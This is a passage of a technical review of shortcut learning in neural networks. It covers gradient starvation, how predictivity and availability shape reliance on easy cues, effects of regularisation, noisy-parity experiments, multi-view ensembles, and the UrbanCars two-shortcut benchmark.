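In their theoretical model, every example of one class contains a frequent feature, and a fraction p of them also contain a rare one. Neither feature appears in the other class, so each always indicates the correct class when present. A network with one hidden layer trains until it is sufficiently confident on every example of the class. They then calculate how confident it would be about an example that contains only the rare feature.

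Under assumptions about the starting weights, the rare feature's score is at most p times the frequent feature's score. The next table gives the resulting upper limits on confidence.

| Confidence at which training stops | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 71% | 61% | 51% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 86% | 72% | 52% |

The network learns the rare feature slowly for two reasons. The feature gets a gradient only from the examples that contain it, and on those the frequent feature has already made the network confident. A simplified version with a fixed output weight shows that the second reason matters more. With p = 0.1, by the time the frequent feature has reached 99.99% confidence, the rare one would have reached about 99.9% on its own, but it reaches at most 72% alongside the frequent feature.

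The limit rises with further training, so the network can eventually learn the rare feature. But for the rare feature to reach 99% at p = 0.1, the network's uncertainty about the frequent feature would have to fall to about 1 in 10²⁰.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a standard deep network on photographs of cats and dogs, after brightening every dog picture and darkening every cat picture. It correctly classified 100% of the training images and of similarly altered test images, but only 43.2% of unaltered test images. They attribute this to starvation, arguing that whiskers and other details appear less often than the difference in brightness. However, the brightness cue was present and correct in every training image, so the result is another case of perfect agreement and does not test what happens when a cue is missing from some of them.

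The theorem implies that an easy cue may itself be starved if it is often missing. For example, a flower might appear in 15% of butterfly photographs, while the butterfly is visible in all of them. If the two were equally easy to learn, the flower's score would be at most 15% of the butterfly's, too little to decide the answer when they conflict.

A natural cue may be much easier to learn than the object, though, and this could make up for its rarity. Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed that the speed at which their model learns a class is roughly proportional to the class's frequency times the size of its input. If the same holds for features within a class, a cue present in 15% of examples would have to be about seven times as strong as the harder feature to be learned equally fast. Even then, it would remove the gradient only on the examples that contain it.

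## When the harder feature is imperfect too, how much reliance on the easy cue is a mistake?

In most of the experiments so far, the harder feature always gives the right label, so a network that has fully learned it gains nothing from the easy cue. If both features are sometimes wrong, the most accurate classifier for the training data usually combines them. Relying on the easy cue is then a mistake only if the network relies on it more than that classifier does.

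### Combining two noisy features

Suppose the harder feature indicates the right label on 90% of examples and the easy cue on 85%, and they fail independently within each class. The best classifier weights each feature by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the harder feature and log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for the cue. When the two agree, the weights add up to 3.93, or 98% confidence. When they disagree, the classifier follows the harder feature, but the weights differ by only 0.46, or 61% confidence.

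The cue changes the classifier's confidence here but never its decision, because it is always weaker than the harder feature. When the features vary in strength from example to example, the cue can change decisions, because a strong value of the cue can outweigh a weak value of the harder feature. In a model from *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), each feature is drawn from a normal distribution centred on +μ for one class and -μ for the other. The best classifier weights each feature in proportion to its μ, which is 1.28 for a harder feature that predicts the class 90% of the time and 1.04 for a cue that does so 85% of the time. Using both gives 95% accuracy, compared with 90% for the harder feature alone.

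With the same weights, accuracy falls to 79% if the cue becomes unrelated to the label and to 63% if the relation reverses, while the harder feature alone would still give 90%. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proves more generally that once a cue is unrelated to the label, any variation it causes in the output adds to the squared error.

A drop in accuracy after such a shift therefore does not show that training went wrong. Ignoring the cue is not always the best response either, because a classifier fitted to the reversed data would give the cue a negative weight and be 95% accurate again. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) gives a similar example with coloured shapes, in which a classifier that uses colour's relationship to the label in the new setting does better than one that uses only shape.

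The best weight on the cue also depends on how redundant the features are. The harder feature stays at 90% in the next table, which compares features that vary independently within each class with features whose within-class correlation is 0.6. The weight on the cue is relative to the weight on the harder feature.

| Predictivity of the easy cue | Best weight on the cue, independent | Accuracy | Best weight on the cue, correlation 0.6 | Accuracy |
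|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00 | 96.5% | 1.00 | 92.4% |
| 85% | 0.81 | 95.0% | 0.41 | 90.7% |
| 78% | 0.60 | 93.3% | 0.00 | 90.0% |
| 70% | 0.41 | 91.7% | -0.25 | 90.6% |

When the features are correlated, the best weight on a cue that is 78% predictive is zero. At 70% the best weight is negative, because the cue mainly carries information about errors it shares with the harder feature, and subtracting part of the cue cancels some of those errors. Predictivity alone therefore doesn't determine how much reliance on the cue is justified.

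### Measuring the excess

In their 2023 experiments, Hermann and colleagues compared a network's reliance on the easy cue with the best classifier's. They drew two features, z_s for the easy cue and z_c for the harder feature, from bell curves like those above, with a within-class correlation of 0.6. The harder feature was always 90% predictive, and they varied the cue's predictivity between 50% and 90%.

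They set availability separately, by multiplying each feature by an amplification factor. They then placed each feature along its own random direction in a vector of 100 numbers and gave the network the sum of the two vectors. A classifier can undo the amplification with a smaller weight, so the size of the factor doesn't change the best classifier's decisions.

To measure reliance, they presented a trained network with 900 combinations of feature values on an even grid. If ŷ is the network's decision, +1 or -1, then

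reliance = average of ŷ × (sign(z_s) - sign(z_c)).

A network's reliance score is 1 if it follows only the easy cue, 0 if it follows both features equally, and -1 if it follows only the harder feature. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus that of the best classifier, found by linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for fitting a straight boundary between two classes.

The standard network had eight layers and trained on 3,200 examples. When the two features were equally predictive, it relied more on the one that was more available. With enough amplification, it relied more on the easy cue even when that cue was less predictive. The result also held with within-class correlations of 0.4 and 0.8.

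Hermann and colleagues plot the decisions of one trained network with a bias of 0.53, but don't give its settings in the caption. The same bias can describe quite different behaviour. If both features are 90% predictive, the best classifier has a reliance of 0, so this network would lean clearly towards the easy cue. If the cue is instead 85% predictive, the formula gives the best classifier a reliance of about -0.67. The network would then rely slightly more on the harder feature, though much less than it should.

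To test the effect of depth, they made the cue 85% predictive and amplified it 64 times as much as the harder feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. To test the activation function, they made both features 90% predictive and amplified the cue 32 times as much. Networks with nonlinear activations (ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, or the S-shaped tanh) had a larger bias than linear ones. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias.

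In another test, Hermann and colleagues gave the two features the same scale but passed the harder one through additional random nonlinear layers before combining the two. Networks favored the feature that had passed through fewer layers.

They then turned the two features into a circle and a square at random positions in an image. The circle's colour showed the value of the easy cue, and the square's colour showed the value of the harder feature. Availability now depended on the number of pixels in each shape. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the bias remained even if the circle was less predictive.

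In the image experiments, the best classifier used the two underlying feature values directly, whereas the network had to find and read two patches of colour. Part of the measured bias may therefore reflect the difficulty of reading a small square accurately, because a classifier that reads the square with some error should rely more on the circle.

### Why nonlinearity could create a bias

Hermann and colleagues explain the difference between linear and ReLU networks using the neural tangent kernel. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another, and it stays fixed during training if the network is extremely wide. The network's output is then a weighted sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are patterns that the network learns independently of one another. A pattern's eigenvalue determines how fast the network learns it.

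They consider two classes that form very tight clusters and calculate how the output changes when one feature becomes slightly more available. In a linear network, only one eigenfunction has an eigenvalue above zero. Making either feature more available just multiplies this eigenfunction by a constant, which doesn't change any decisions. The network is therefore equally sensitive to the availability of both features.

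A ReLU network has two such eigenfunctions. Rescaling a feature changes the proportions in which they combine, and so changes the shape of the output. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of its class averages from zero. Hermann and colleagues proved that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product

a × μ.

A less predictive feature has a smaller μ, but enough amplification can make up for it. If the harder feature is 90% predictive and the cue is 85% predictive, the cue has the larger product of μ and amplification once it is amplified more than 1.24 times as much as the harder feature.

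The proof gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The sensitivities to the two features differ only from the ninth derivative onwards, and the proof replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. It also assumes tight clusters, but in the experiments at least 10% of each feature's values fell on the wrong side of zero.

Hermann and colleagues call shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, but a result for two-layer ReLU networks cannot support a claim that strong. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) tested learned activation functions on collages of digits and photographs. These functions could steer the network towards particular features but did not completely prevent shortcut learning.

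Linear networks can also have this problem. Puli and colleagues showed that a linear model can rely on an amplified cue when it has many noise inputs that it can use to memorise the exceptions. Hermann and colleagues' theorem does not include such inputs.

### When the clusters are not tight

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue that the tight clusters obscure another source of reliance on the easy cue in linear networks. In their model, most training examples belong to clusters defined by the easy cue, and a minority belong to clusters where the cue does not indicate the label. They found that the directions of larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

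The larger clusters can also have more influence after training has finished. Suppose a share π of examples lies in clusters along one direction, at distance 1 from the centre, and the examples in every cluster have variance v in each direction. With squared error, the best linear function gives that direction the weight

π / (v + π).

If 95% of examples lie along the cue's direction and 5% along the harder feature's, the weights on the cue and the harder feature are 0.99 and 0.83 when v = 0.01, but 0.90 and 0.33 when v = 0.1. As v approaches zero, both weights approach 1 and cluster size stops mattering, as long as both clusters contain some examples. Lim and colleagues saw the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network, where the boundary shifted towards the larger clusters only if the clusters were spread out.

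This finding seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues' claim about linear networks because the two papers measure different things. For two classes, the linear function with the lowest squared error has the same direction as the boundary from linear discriminant analysis. A fully trained linear network in Lim and colleagues' model would therefore have a shortcut bias of zero by Hermann and colleagues' definition. Its reliance on the cue is correct for the training distribution if it can only draw a straight boundary, but that reliance causes errors when the minority clusters become common.

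Lim and colleagues also question whether confident predictions are the main cause of shortcut learning. Pezeshki and colleagues reduced reliance on shortcuts by penalising large output scores, as did Puli and colleagues. Lim and colleagues proved that as this penalty becomes very strong, a linear network's boundary approaches the one that squared error would give. That boundary still favours the larger clusters, so controlling confidence can't remove this part of the reliance.

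### Can predictivity and availability vary separately?

In Hermann and colleagues' generator, an experimenter can change the cue's predictivity without changing its amplification. Lim and colleagues instead measured availability by how closely a labelling of the examples matches the leading eigenfunctions of the network's kernel. A labelling that matches them closely should be quick to learn.

They put a small patch in the corner of handwritten digits and found, as expected, that a larger patch had higher availability. But availability also rose when the patch agreed with the true label more often, even though nothing else about it changed. Patch size and agreement with the label are therefore set separately when the data are made, but both affect how available the patch is to the network.

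One likely reason is that a real network's kernel changes during training to reflect what the network has learned, including the labels. The overlap between the features may also contribute. When colour and digit shape nearly always go together, a pattern that separates the shapes also separates the colours. Raising the agreement rate may therefore favour the easy cue by making it both more informative and easier to learn.

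The measure has clear weaknesses. Availability was 0.098 higher for the cue than for the true label in coloured digits (uncertainty 0.013), but only 0.015 higher in Waterbirds (uncertainty 0.045). Lim and colleagues also chose the "shortcut" labelling for Waterbirds after looking at the network's predictions. That labelling counted an image as a waterbird only if both the bird and the background fitted, so it does not measure the background alone.

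In a network trained from random weights on images with the birds shrunk by 40%, the background had lower availability than the true label, yet the network's predictions followed the background more closely. The network had first learned to classify every image as a landbird, the more common class, and the true labels happened to match those early predictions better than the backgrounds did.

Pretraining also affects availability. When a network started from random weights and was trained on pictures of dogs and cats whose brightness matched the species 95% of the time, brightness was more available than the true label early and late in training. In a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, the true label was more available throughout.

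### A complicated feature or an unreliable one?

A network may rely on the easy cue because the harder feature is complicated, or because it is noisy and doesn't fully determine the label. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, tested these two causes separately with points in a plane. They made the easy cue match the label in most of the training data and set it independently of the label in the rest. If half of the independent values match the label by chance, setting the cue independently in 1% of the data gives a conflict rate q of 0.5%.

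They compared three tasks:

| Task | Harder feature | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | A straight line separates the classes perfectly | Almost no reliance on the cue to reduce |
| Difficult | A curved boundary separates the classes perfectly | Less reliance on the cue |
| Impossible | The classes overlap, so no boundary is perfect | More reliance on the cue, mainly when independent examples are rare |

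On the easy task, ordinary training worked well until about 99% of the data came from the part where the cue always matched, and accuracy in the tests at that level fell by less than 1%. On the difficult task, reliance on the cue grew as the boundary became more complicated. Larger networks needed the cue less because they could represent the complicated boundary better.

Greater capacity can't make an unreliable feature reliable, so in the overlapping region of the impossible task, the best classifier for the training data should follow the cue wherever the cue is clear. But this does not explain why larger networks relied on the cue more. They may have used the extra capacity to memorise the few examples that contradicted it, as in the experiments by Shah and colleagues and by Bayat and colleagues.

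Sreekumar and Boddeti measured how far accuracy fell when the cue became independent of the label, but they did not compare this with the fall for the best classifier. Their results on the impossible task therefore don't separate correct reliance on the cue from excess reliance. They also used a modified training procedure for the difficult and impossible tasks, with separate batches for the two kinds of data, so accuracy may fall by a different amount under ordinary training.

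Noise can also blur this distinction in image experiments. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that adding random noise to coloured digits made networks rely more on colour. They describe this as an amplified bias, since the noise carries no information about the label. However, pixel noise probably obscures a digit's shape more than its average colour, so the best classifier should rely more on colour too. Smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour. Because batch size doesn't change the data or the best classifier, this result is better evidence that training affects excess reliance on colour.

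Noise may also determine whether the network learns the harder feature at all. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyses a model in which the harder feature must be less noisy than the cue to guarantee that it can be decoded from the features learned in ordinary training.

### How regularisation spreads the weight

Even when the harder feature is reliable, a penalty on large weights can make a linear model use the easy cue. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) calculate how much the model relies on the cue. They study linear regression in which the label depends only on the harder feature, apart from random noise. The easy cue is correlated with the harder feature but adds no information about the label once that feature is known.

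Reliance on the easy cue is measured by replacing the harder feature with one from an unrelated example and calculating how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label. With no penalty and more examples than weights, this quantity is zero on average. The cue cannot improve the model's predictions, because the harder feature already predicts everything that can be predicted.

A ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, changes this. If two features are nearly identical, a weight of 0.5 on each gives almost the same output as a weight of 1 on one of them, but the sum of squares is 0.5 instead of 1. The penalty therefore favours splitting the weight between them.

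For a single pair of features with equal variance, the formula is simple. Let α be their correlation, which is 2r - 1 if both features take the values +1 and -1 equally often and agree on a share r of examples. With an effective penalty τ, the weight on the easy cue is

ατ / ((1 + τ)² - α²).

| Effective penalty τ | Harder feature, r = 75% | Easy cue, r = 75% | Harder feature, r = 95% | Easy cue, r = 95% |
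|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The same penalty puts much more weight on the cue when the features overlap more. As the penalty increases, the weight on the cue rises at first and then falls, as Bombari and Mondelli found for their measure of reliance. It falls because a strong penalty shrinks every weight, but the cue's share of the total keeps growing, so reliance does not shift back to the harder feature.

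When each feature consists of many numbers, the overlap is measured by how much the cue still varies once the harder feature is known. The less it still varies, the more a model can rely on the cue. A model can also rely more on the cue when the cue's variation is concentrated in a few directions, which Bombari and Mondelli treat as a form of simplicity. In their tests on photographs of boats and trucks, the more evenly they spread the background's variation across directions, the less a linear model relied on the background.

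Some penalty usually improves accuracy because it keeps the model from fitting noise in the labels. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough data and a harder feature whose components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the penalty with the lowest test error lies in the range where increasing the penalty still increases reliance on the cue. An engineer who tunes the penalty on data like the training set will therefore choose a model that relies somewhat on the cue.

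Whether this reliance is a mistake depends on what the network is compared with. With unlimited data, the best model would ignore the cue, but with limited data, a model that uses it a little can predict better as long as the correlation lasts. Marty and colleagues' compression account also favours a simple cue when examples are few. A network can thus rely on the cue more than the best classifier for the whole distribution would, and still make good use of a small training set.

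Nonlinear networks may behave as if they were trained with a penalty even when none is set. Bombari and Mondelli proved this for a random-features model, a very wide network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. Its predictions approach those of linear regression with an added ridge penalty, whose size depends on how nonlinear the activation function is. In one test, tanh units gave an effective penalty of about 0.05, and the model relied on the cue. Almost linear units gave a penalty of about 0.005, and reliance was close to zero.

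Two-layer networks with all weights trained also relied on the cue when there was almost no explicit penalty, both on coloured digits and on boats and trucks. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that nonlinear units increase the bias, and offers an explanation that does not require tight clusters.

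## What happens when many cues overlap?

Shah and colleagues paired one simple feature with as many as 249 complex ones. Natural images often have the opposite mix, with many easy cues and one harder feature. For several weak cues to hinder learning of the harder feature the way a perfect cue does, they must together leave little information for it to add.

Suppose five easy cues each have an agreement rate of 60% and fail independently within each class. A majority vote among them is right 68% of the time. A unanimous vote is right 88% of the time, but more than half of all votes split three to two, and those are right only 60% of the time. Even a network that uses all five cues as well as possible is therefore uncertain about most examples.

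The table compares these cues with stronger ones. The harder feature always predicts the label correctly, and the relative gradient is calculated as before.

| Easy cues | Best accuracy from the cues | Remaining information | Relative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 60% | 60% | 0.97 bits | 0.96 |
| Five at 60%, independent | 68% | 0.87 bits | 0.83 |
| One at 95% | 95% | 0.29 bits | 0.19 |
| Two at 95%, independent | 95% | 0.12 bits | 0.10 |
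| One at 100% | 100% | 0 bits | 0 |

Five weak cues leave most of the gradient for learning the harder feature. Reaching 95% accuracy would take about 65 such cues together, and they would still leave about 0.19 bits of uncertainty about the label. If the five cues always failed on the same examples, they would predict the label no better than one.

Adding a second 95% cue to the first does not raise the best possible accuracy, because the network can only guess when the two disagree. But it makes the network much more confident when they agree, which more than halves the remaining information about the label and nearly halves the gradient.

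### Five weak cues and one perfect feature

In *Sometimes less is more* (2026), Alasdair Paren tested almost exactly this case, using features called noisy parities. Each feature is a string of d bits in its own part of the input. The label depends on whether a fixed, randomly chosen half of those bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The other bits are irrelevant.

A network has to find which half of a feature's bits are relevant. There are 6 choices for a 4-bit feature, 70 for 8 bits and 924 for 12 bits, so longer features are less available. A 2-bit feature has only one relevant bit, so its parity is the value of that bit. To lower a feature's predictivity, Paren flips one relevant bit in some examples, which makes the parity indicate the wrong label.

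Paren trained small fully connected networks and small transformers. With 8,000 examples, both reliably learned a single noiseless parity of up to 16 bits. With 80,000 examples, the fully connected networks learned a 22-bit parity.

Transformers can fail to learn a long parity even when there is no easier cue. When the number of updates stayed at 10,000, they did worse with more data. Their test accuracy on an 18-bit parity was 76% with 8,000 examples but 50% with 80,000, and with 80,000 they had not fitted the training data either. With ten times as many updates, they learned this parity perfectly from 80,000 examples. When every batch contained new examples, 10,000 updates were not enough for them to learn parities of 12 or more bits.

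Paren then combined an 8-bit feature that was 85% predictive with a 6- to 12-bit feature that was 50% to 100% predictive. The less predictive feature was wrong whenever the more predictive one was, so it added no information once the other was known. With 80,000 or more examples, both architectures learned to use the more predictive feature in every combination, as long as the transformers trained for longer on larger datasets.

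The main test combined five features that were each 60% predictive with one that was perfectly predictive. Networks trained for 100,000 updates on 8,000 examples. Both architectures fitted about 99.9% of the training data, but they had difficulty using the perfect feature once it had 10 or more bits. When the weak features had only 2 bits each, this difficulty appeared only when the perfect feature had 14 bits.

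This looks like suppression, since the same kinds of network can learn a 16-bit parity on its own. But the weak features also add bits that the network must rule out. With five 4-bit features beside a 10-bit one, it has to find 5 relevant bits among 30, and there are 142,506 ways to choose them. The next table gives this count for the longest perfect feature the networks learned and the shortest one they struggled with.

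| Bits in each weak feature | Bits in the perfect feature | Possible sets of relevant bits | Result with 8,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 74,613 | Learned |
| 2 | 14 | 346,104 | Not learned |
| 4 | 8 | 20,475 | Learned |
| 4 | 10 | 142,506 | Not learned |
| 6 | 8 | 73,815 | Learned |
| 6 | 10 | 658,008 | Not learned |

The count separates the successes from the failures, and it would not change if the weak features predicted nothing. It is only a rough measure of difficulty, because parities with more relevant bits are also harder to learn for other reasons.

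The extra bits also make memorisation easier. Five 2-bit features have only 1,024 combinations, so each one appears about eight times in 8,000 examples, often with different labels. Five 4-bit features have about a million combinations, so nearly every training example has a unique one.

Repeating the experiment with the weak features at 50% predictivity would show whether their information about the label matters. Paren included such a setting only in the two-feature runs, where the extra noise bits usually had little effect but mattered more when data were scarce.

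When every batch contained new examples, the fully connected networks became more accurate in every case, so too little data had caused at least part of their difficulty. The transformers often became less accurate, much as they did with a single long parity. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that weak cues suppress a perfect feature because they are predictive.

### Five features with nested errors

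When cues are independent, a vote among them can correct individual mistakes. Paren built another dataset where voting helps much less. Its five features have 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 bits and are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% predictive. Whenever a longer feature is wrong, all the shorter ones are wrong too. A majority vote among the five is right on 80% of examples, and on 10% of examples only the 12-bit feature is right.

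When the four shorter features disagree, the 10-bit feature always predicts the label correctly, but when all four agree, their prediction is wrong one time in seven. The 12-bit feature adds 0.41 bits of information about the label beyond what these four provide together.

No network came close to 100% test accuracy. With 8,000 examples, the best network, a small transformer, reached about 78%, slightly less than the 8-bit feature alone would give. Almost all the small fully connected networks memorised the training data and did much worse. With larger datasets, the fully connected networks did better than the transformers, which never fully fitted the training data.

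Across the experiments, transformers handled noisy features better, while fully connected networks handled long ones better. The difference may not come from architecture alone, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and were trained with a lower learning rate and more regularisation. The 12-bit feature is also hidden among 40 bits in this dataset, so its difficulty has more than one possible cause.

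### When some images lack a feature

In Paren's data, every example contains every feature. In photographs, parts of an object are often out of sight, so a car seen from the front may show its headlights but not its wheels. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) call such data "multi-view" in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. Each class has several features that are each enough to identify it, and some images lack some of them. Learning to use headlights can still hinder learning to use wheels, or the reverse, even though neither feature is a shortcut.

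In their example, 80% of the images in a class show both features, 10% show only the first and 10% only the second. Each image also contains a feature from the other class at a tenth of the strength, as when a headlight looks slightly like a cat's eye.

Because the starting weights are random, some hidden units respond slightly more to headlights and others to wheels. Allen-Zhu and Li analyse a network whose activation function is curved near zero, which makes the push on a small response proportional to the cube of that response. A unit that responds 10% more strongly to a feature therefore gets a push about 33% larger, so its small lead grows quickly.

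Suppose the network learns headlights before wheels. It soon classifies the 90% of car images with headlights correctly and with a large margin, so those images add almost nothing more to the gradient. Wheels also appear in 90% of car images, but only the 10% that show wheels without headlights still provide a gradient for learning them. The network fits those images by memorising their noise. Training accuracy reaches 100% but test accuracy stays at 90%, because in a new image with wheels but no headlights, the only feature the network detects is the faint trace of the other class.

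Allen-Zhu and Li proved this for a two-layer convolutional network when the number of classes, k, is large. If a share μ of images shows only one feature, the network's test error is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. In the main version of the theorem, the training set contains only about k^0.2 such images per class, or about four when k is 1,000. In a large dataset, 10% of a class could be hundreds of images, which might be enough for the network to learn the missing feature.

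### Why ensembles recover more features

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. If each network has a 50% chance of learning the wheels, ten networks will all miss them about 0.1% of the time. On an image that shows only wheels, the networks that learned wheels produce a strong score and the others a weak one, so the average is usually right. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a fairly small ensemble reduces the error to at most 0.001μ.

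On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, single ResNet-34 networks averaged 71.7% accuracy, while an ensemble of ten reached 76.9%. Training all ten together as one large network gave only 68.9%, so the ensemble's benefit did not come from size.

A single network trained to match the ensemble's output probabilities reached 73.7%, so a network of the original size could learn more than it did in ordinary training. On the multi-view account, a network trained on the true labels learns less because one feature is enough to fit most images. The ensemble's outputs are higher when both features are present, so a network must learn both to match them.

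Allen-Zhu and Li looked for this kind of redundancy in real images by freezing the early layers of a trained network and giving new networks only an eighth of the channels those layers produced. In one test, single networks' accuracy fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, but an ensemble's fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%. The channels seem to contain several overlapping ways to identify the same classes, and different networks learn different ones.

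Ensembles can help in this way only if their networks learn different features. In the 2020 experiments by Shah and colleagues, ensembles of five and ten networks raised accuracy by about 15 and 20 points when all 50 features were equally complex five-slabs. Ensembles produced no such gain with the linear feature that was ambiguous on half the examples, because every network relied on it. A perfect easy cue should also prevent the gain, since every network relied on that too.

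Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles may help in practice by combining several simple, noisy features, such as colour and texture, rather than by learning complex ones such as shape. On this view, an ensemble recovers features about as easy as the ones each network learned, but not the harder feature.

Every network can also learn the same feature because it is more common than the others. In an experiment from *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (2024), each class had three features, with frequencies of 80%, 15% and 5%. With ordinary training, the network learned only the most common one. Blanking out random patches of the input helped it learn the 15% feature as well. With CutMix, which pastes part of one example into another and mixes their labels, it learned all three almost equally well.

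More recent results support the value of random starting weights. In 2026, Yunis found that features from an ensemble of image networks were much more useful on a different kind of data than those from a single network with more parameters. Barring each new network from the strongest directions of earlier ones had made networks use the photographs in the stacked images, but it gave no further gain here. Making the networks' internal representations less alike did help with images. In language modelling, Yunis found no version of this method that beat networks differing only in their random starting weights.

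### A learned feature in a minor direction

Easy features can also affect how a network represents a harder feature it has learned perfectly well. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small fully connected networks to output several properties of 32 binary inputs. An easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was the parity of four others.

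The properties were independent and each had its own output, so learning an easy one could not reduce the loss on the hard one. The experiment therefore shows how easy features affect the representation when they do not compete to predict a label. It does not test redundant cues for the same label.

The networks classified both properties perfectly on new inputs, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Lampinen and colleagues ranked the directions in that layer by how much the activity varied along them. With one easy property, the hard one appeared in the third direction. Each additional easy property moved it down one place, so it appeared in the sixth direction when there were four. In one network, keeping only the top two directions left accuracy on the easy property perfect but reduced accuracy on the hard one to chance.

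Learning order explains part of this gap, since training on the hard property first narrowed it but did not close it. In another experiment with four properties, adding easy ones reduced the variation in the representation due to the others. Yet the networks reliably learned the hardest property only when the other three were all easy, so its smaller share did not mean that they had learned it less well.

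The imbalance matters if a later task uses the same representation. Lampinen and colleagues froze the representation and trained classifiers on it to predict a new label that depended equally on an easy and a hard property. When both properties were weakly predictive, the classifiers relied on them about equally, but they relied more on the easy one as both became more predictive. A feature that varies little in the representation needs a larger weight to have the same effect, so gradient training is likely to learn it later.

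The pattern has exceptions. Residual image networks represented shape more strongly than colour in pictures of single objects, although they learned colour first. With some optimizers, including Adam, moderate dropout removed or reversed the gap by the end of training.

### Removing one of two shortcuts

When an image contains two shortcuts for the same label, making a network rely less on one can lead to more errors from the other. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a planted dataset, UrbanCars. The task is to tell city cars (such as sedans and hatchbacks) from country vehicles (such as trucks and vans). The two shortcuts are the city or country background each vehicle is pasted onto and the object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

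The background and the object each match the vehicle on 95% of training images, independently of each other. Both match on 90.25% of images, exactly one matches on 9.5%, and neither matches on 0.25%. Given both cues, the vehicle itself can add 0.12 bits of information about the label, mostly on images where the cues disagree.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image network that reached 97.6% accuracy on data with the same mixture as the training set. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues were wrong. Group reweighting gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, while equal sampling discards images until all groups are the same size. Both methods need labels for the cues.

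| Training method | Cues with labels | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | -15.3 | -11.2 | -69.2 |
| Group reweighting | Background | -4.2 | -26.9 | -56.5 |
| Group reweighting | Object | -31.4 | -0.5 | -54.9 |
| Group reweighting | Both | -10.9 | -3.6 | -16.4 |
| Equal sampling | Background | +1.3 | -36.4 | -35.8 |
| Equal sampling | Object | -60.2 | +2.5 | -62.4 |
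| Equal sampling | Both | -4.7 | -0.3 | -6.3 |

With ordinary training, the drop in accuracy when both cues are wrong is far larger than the sum of the drops when each is wrong alone. The vehicle and the correct cue can usually outweigh a single wrong cue, but the vehicle has to outweigh two wrong cues by itself.

Li and colleagues conclude that reducing reliance on one shortcut amplifies reliance on the other. However, a larger drop in accuracy does not prove that the network gives the other cue more weight. Suppose the background, the object and the vehicle contribute 2, 2 and 1 to the network's score. If only the object points to the wrong class, the score for the correct class is 2 - 2 + 1 = 1, and the network answers correctly. If training removes the background's contribution, the score becomes -2 + 1 = -1 and the network answers incorrectly, although the object's weight is the same.

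The weight may also increase because removing the background's influence makes the network less confident, which leaves a larger gradient for learning the object. The drop in accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. In every row of the table, the loss when both cues are wrong is smaller than with ordinary training, so correcting for one cue still helped in the hardest cases.

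Correcting for both cues works better but can discard much of the data. Equal sampling keeps only as many images from each group as the smallest group contains. Balancing one cue this way leaves about 10% of the training set, while balancing both leaves only 1%. Accuracy on the original mixture fell to 71.1%.

Methods that try to identify shortcuts without labels have another difficulty because networks learn the two cues at different times. After one pass through the data, the network's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. One method infers the shortcut from the mistakes of a partly trained network. When that network was trained for one pass, the method reduced the loss from a wrong background to 4.2 points but increased the loss from a wrong object to 24.7. When it was trained for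 two passes, the loss was 21.5 points from a wrong background and 6.8 from a wrong object.

Li and colleagues got better results by swapping both backgrounds and objects between classes during training. They fitted a separate last layer for each kind of altered image and trained another classifier to combine these layers. With this method, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both.

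ImageNet also contains a natural shortcut, because many of its training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. But accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, since the validation images of cartons originally had no watermark.

The evidence that correcting one cue makes another worse is weaker on ImageNet. When Li and colleagues retrained the last layer on images with altered textures, the accuracy gain from a watermark on the carton class grew from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so this is a difference of three images. Training on watermarked images cut the overall accuracy drop caused by watermarks from 25.4 to 5.8 points, while the drop caused by changed backgrounds rose only from 5.19 to 5.34.

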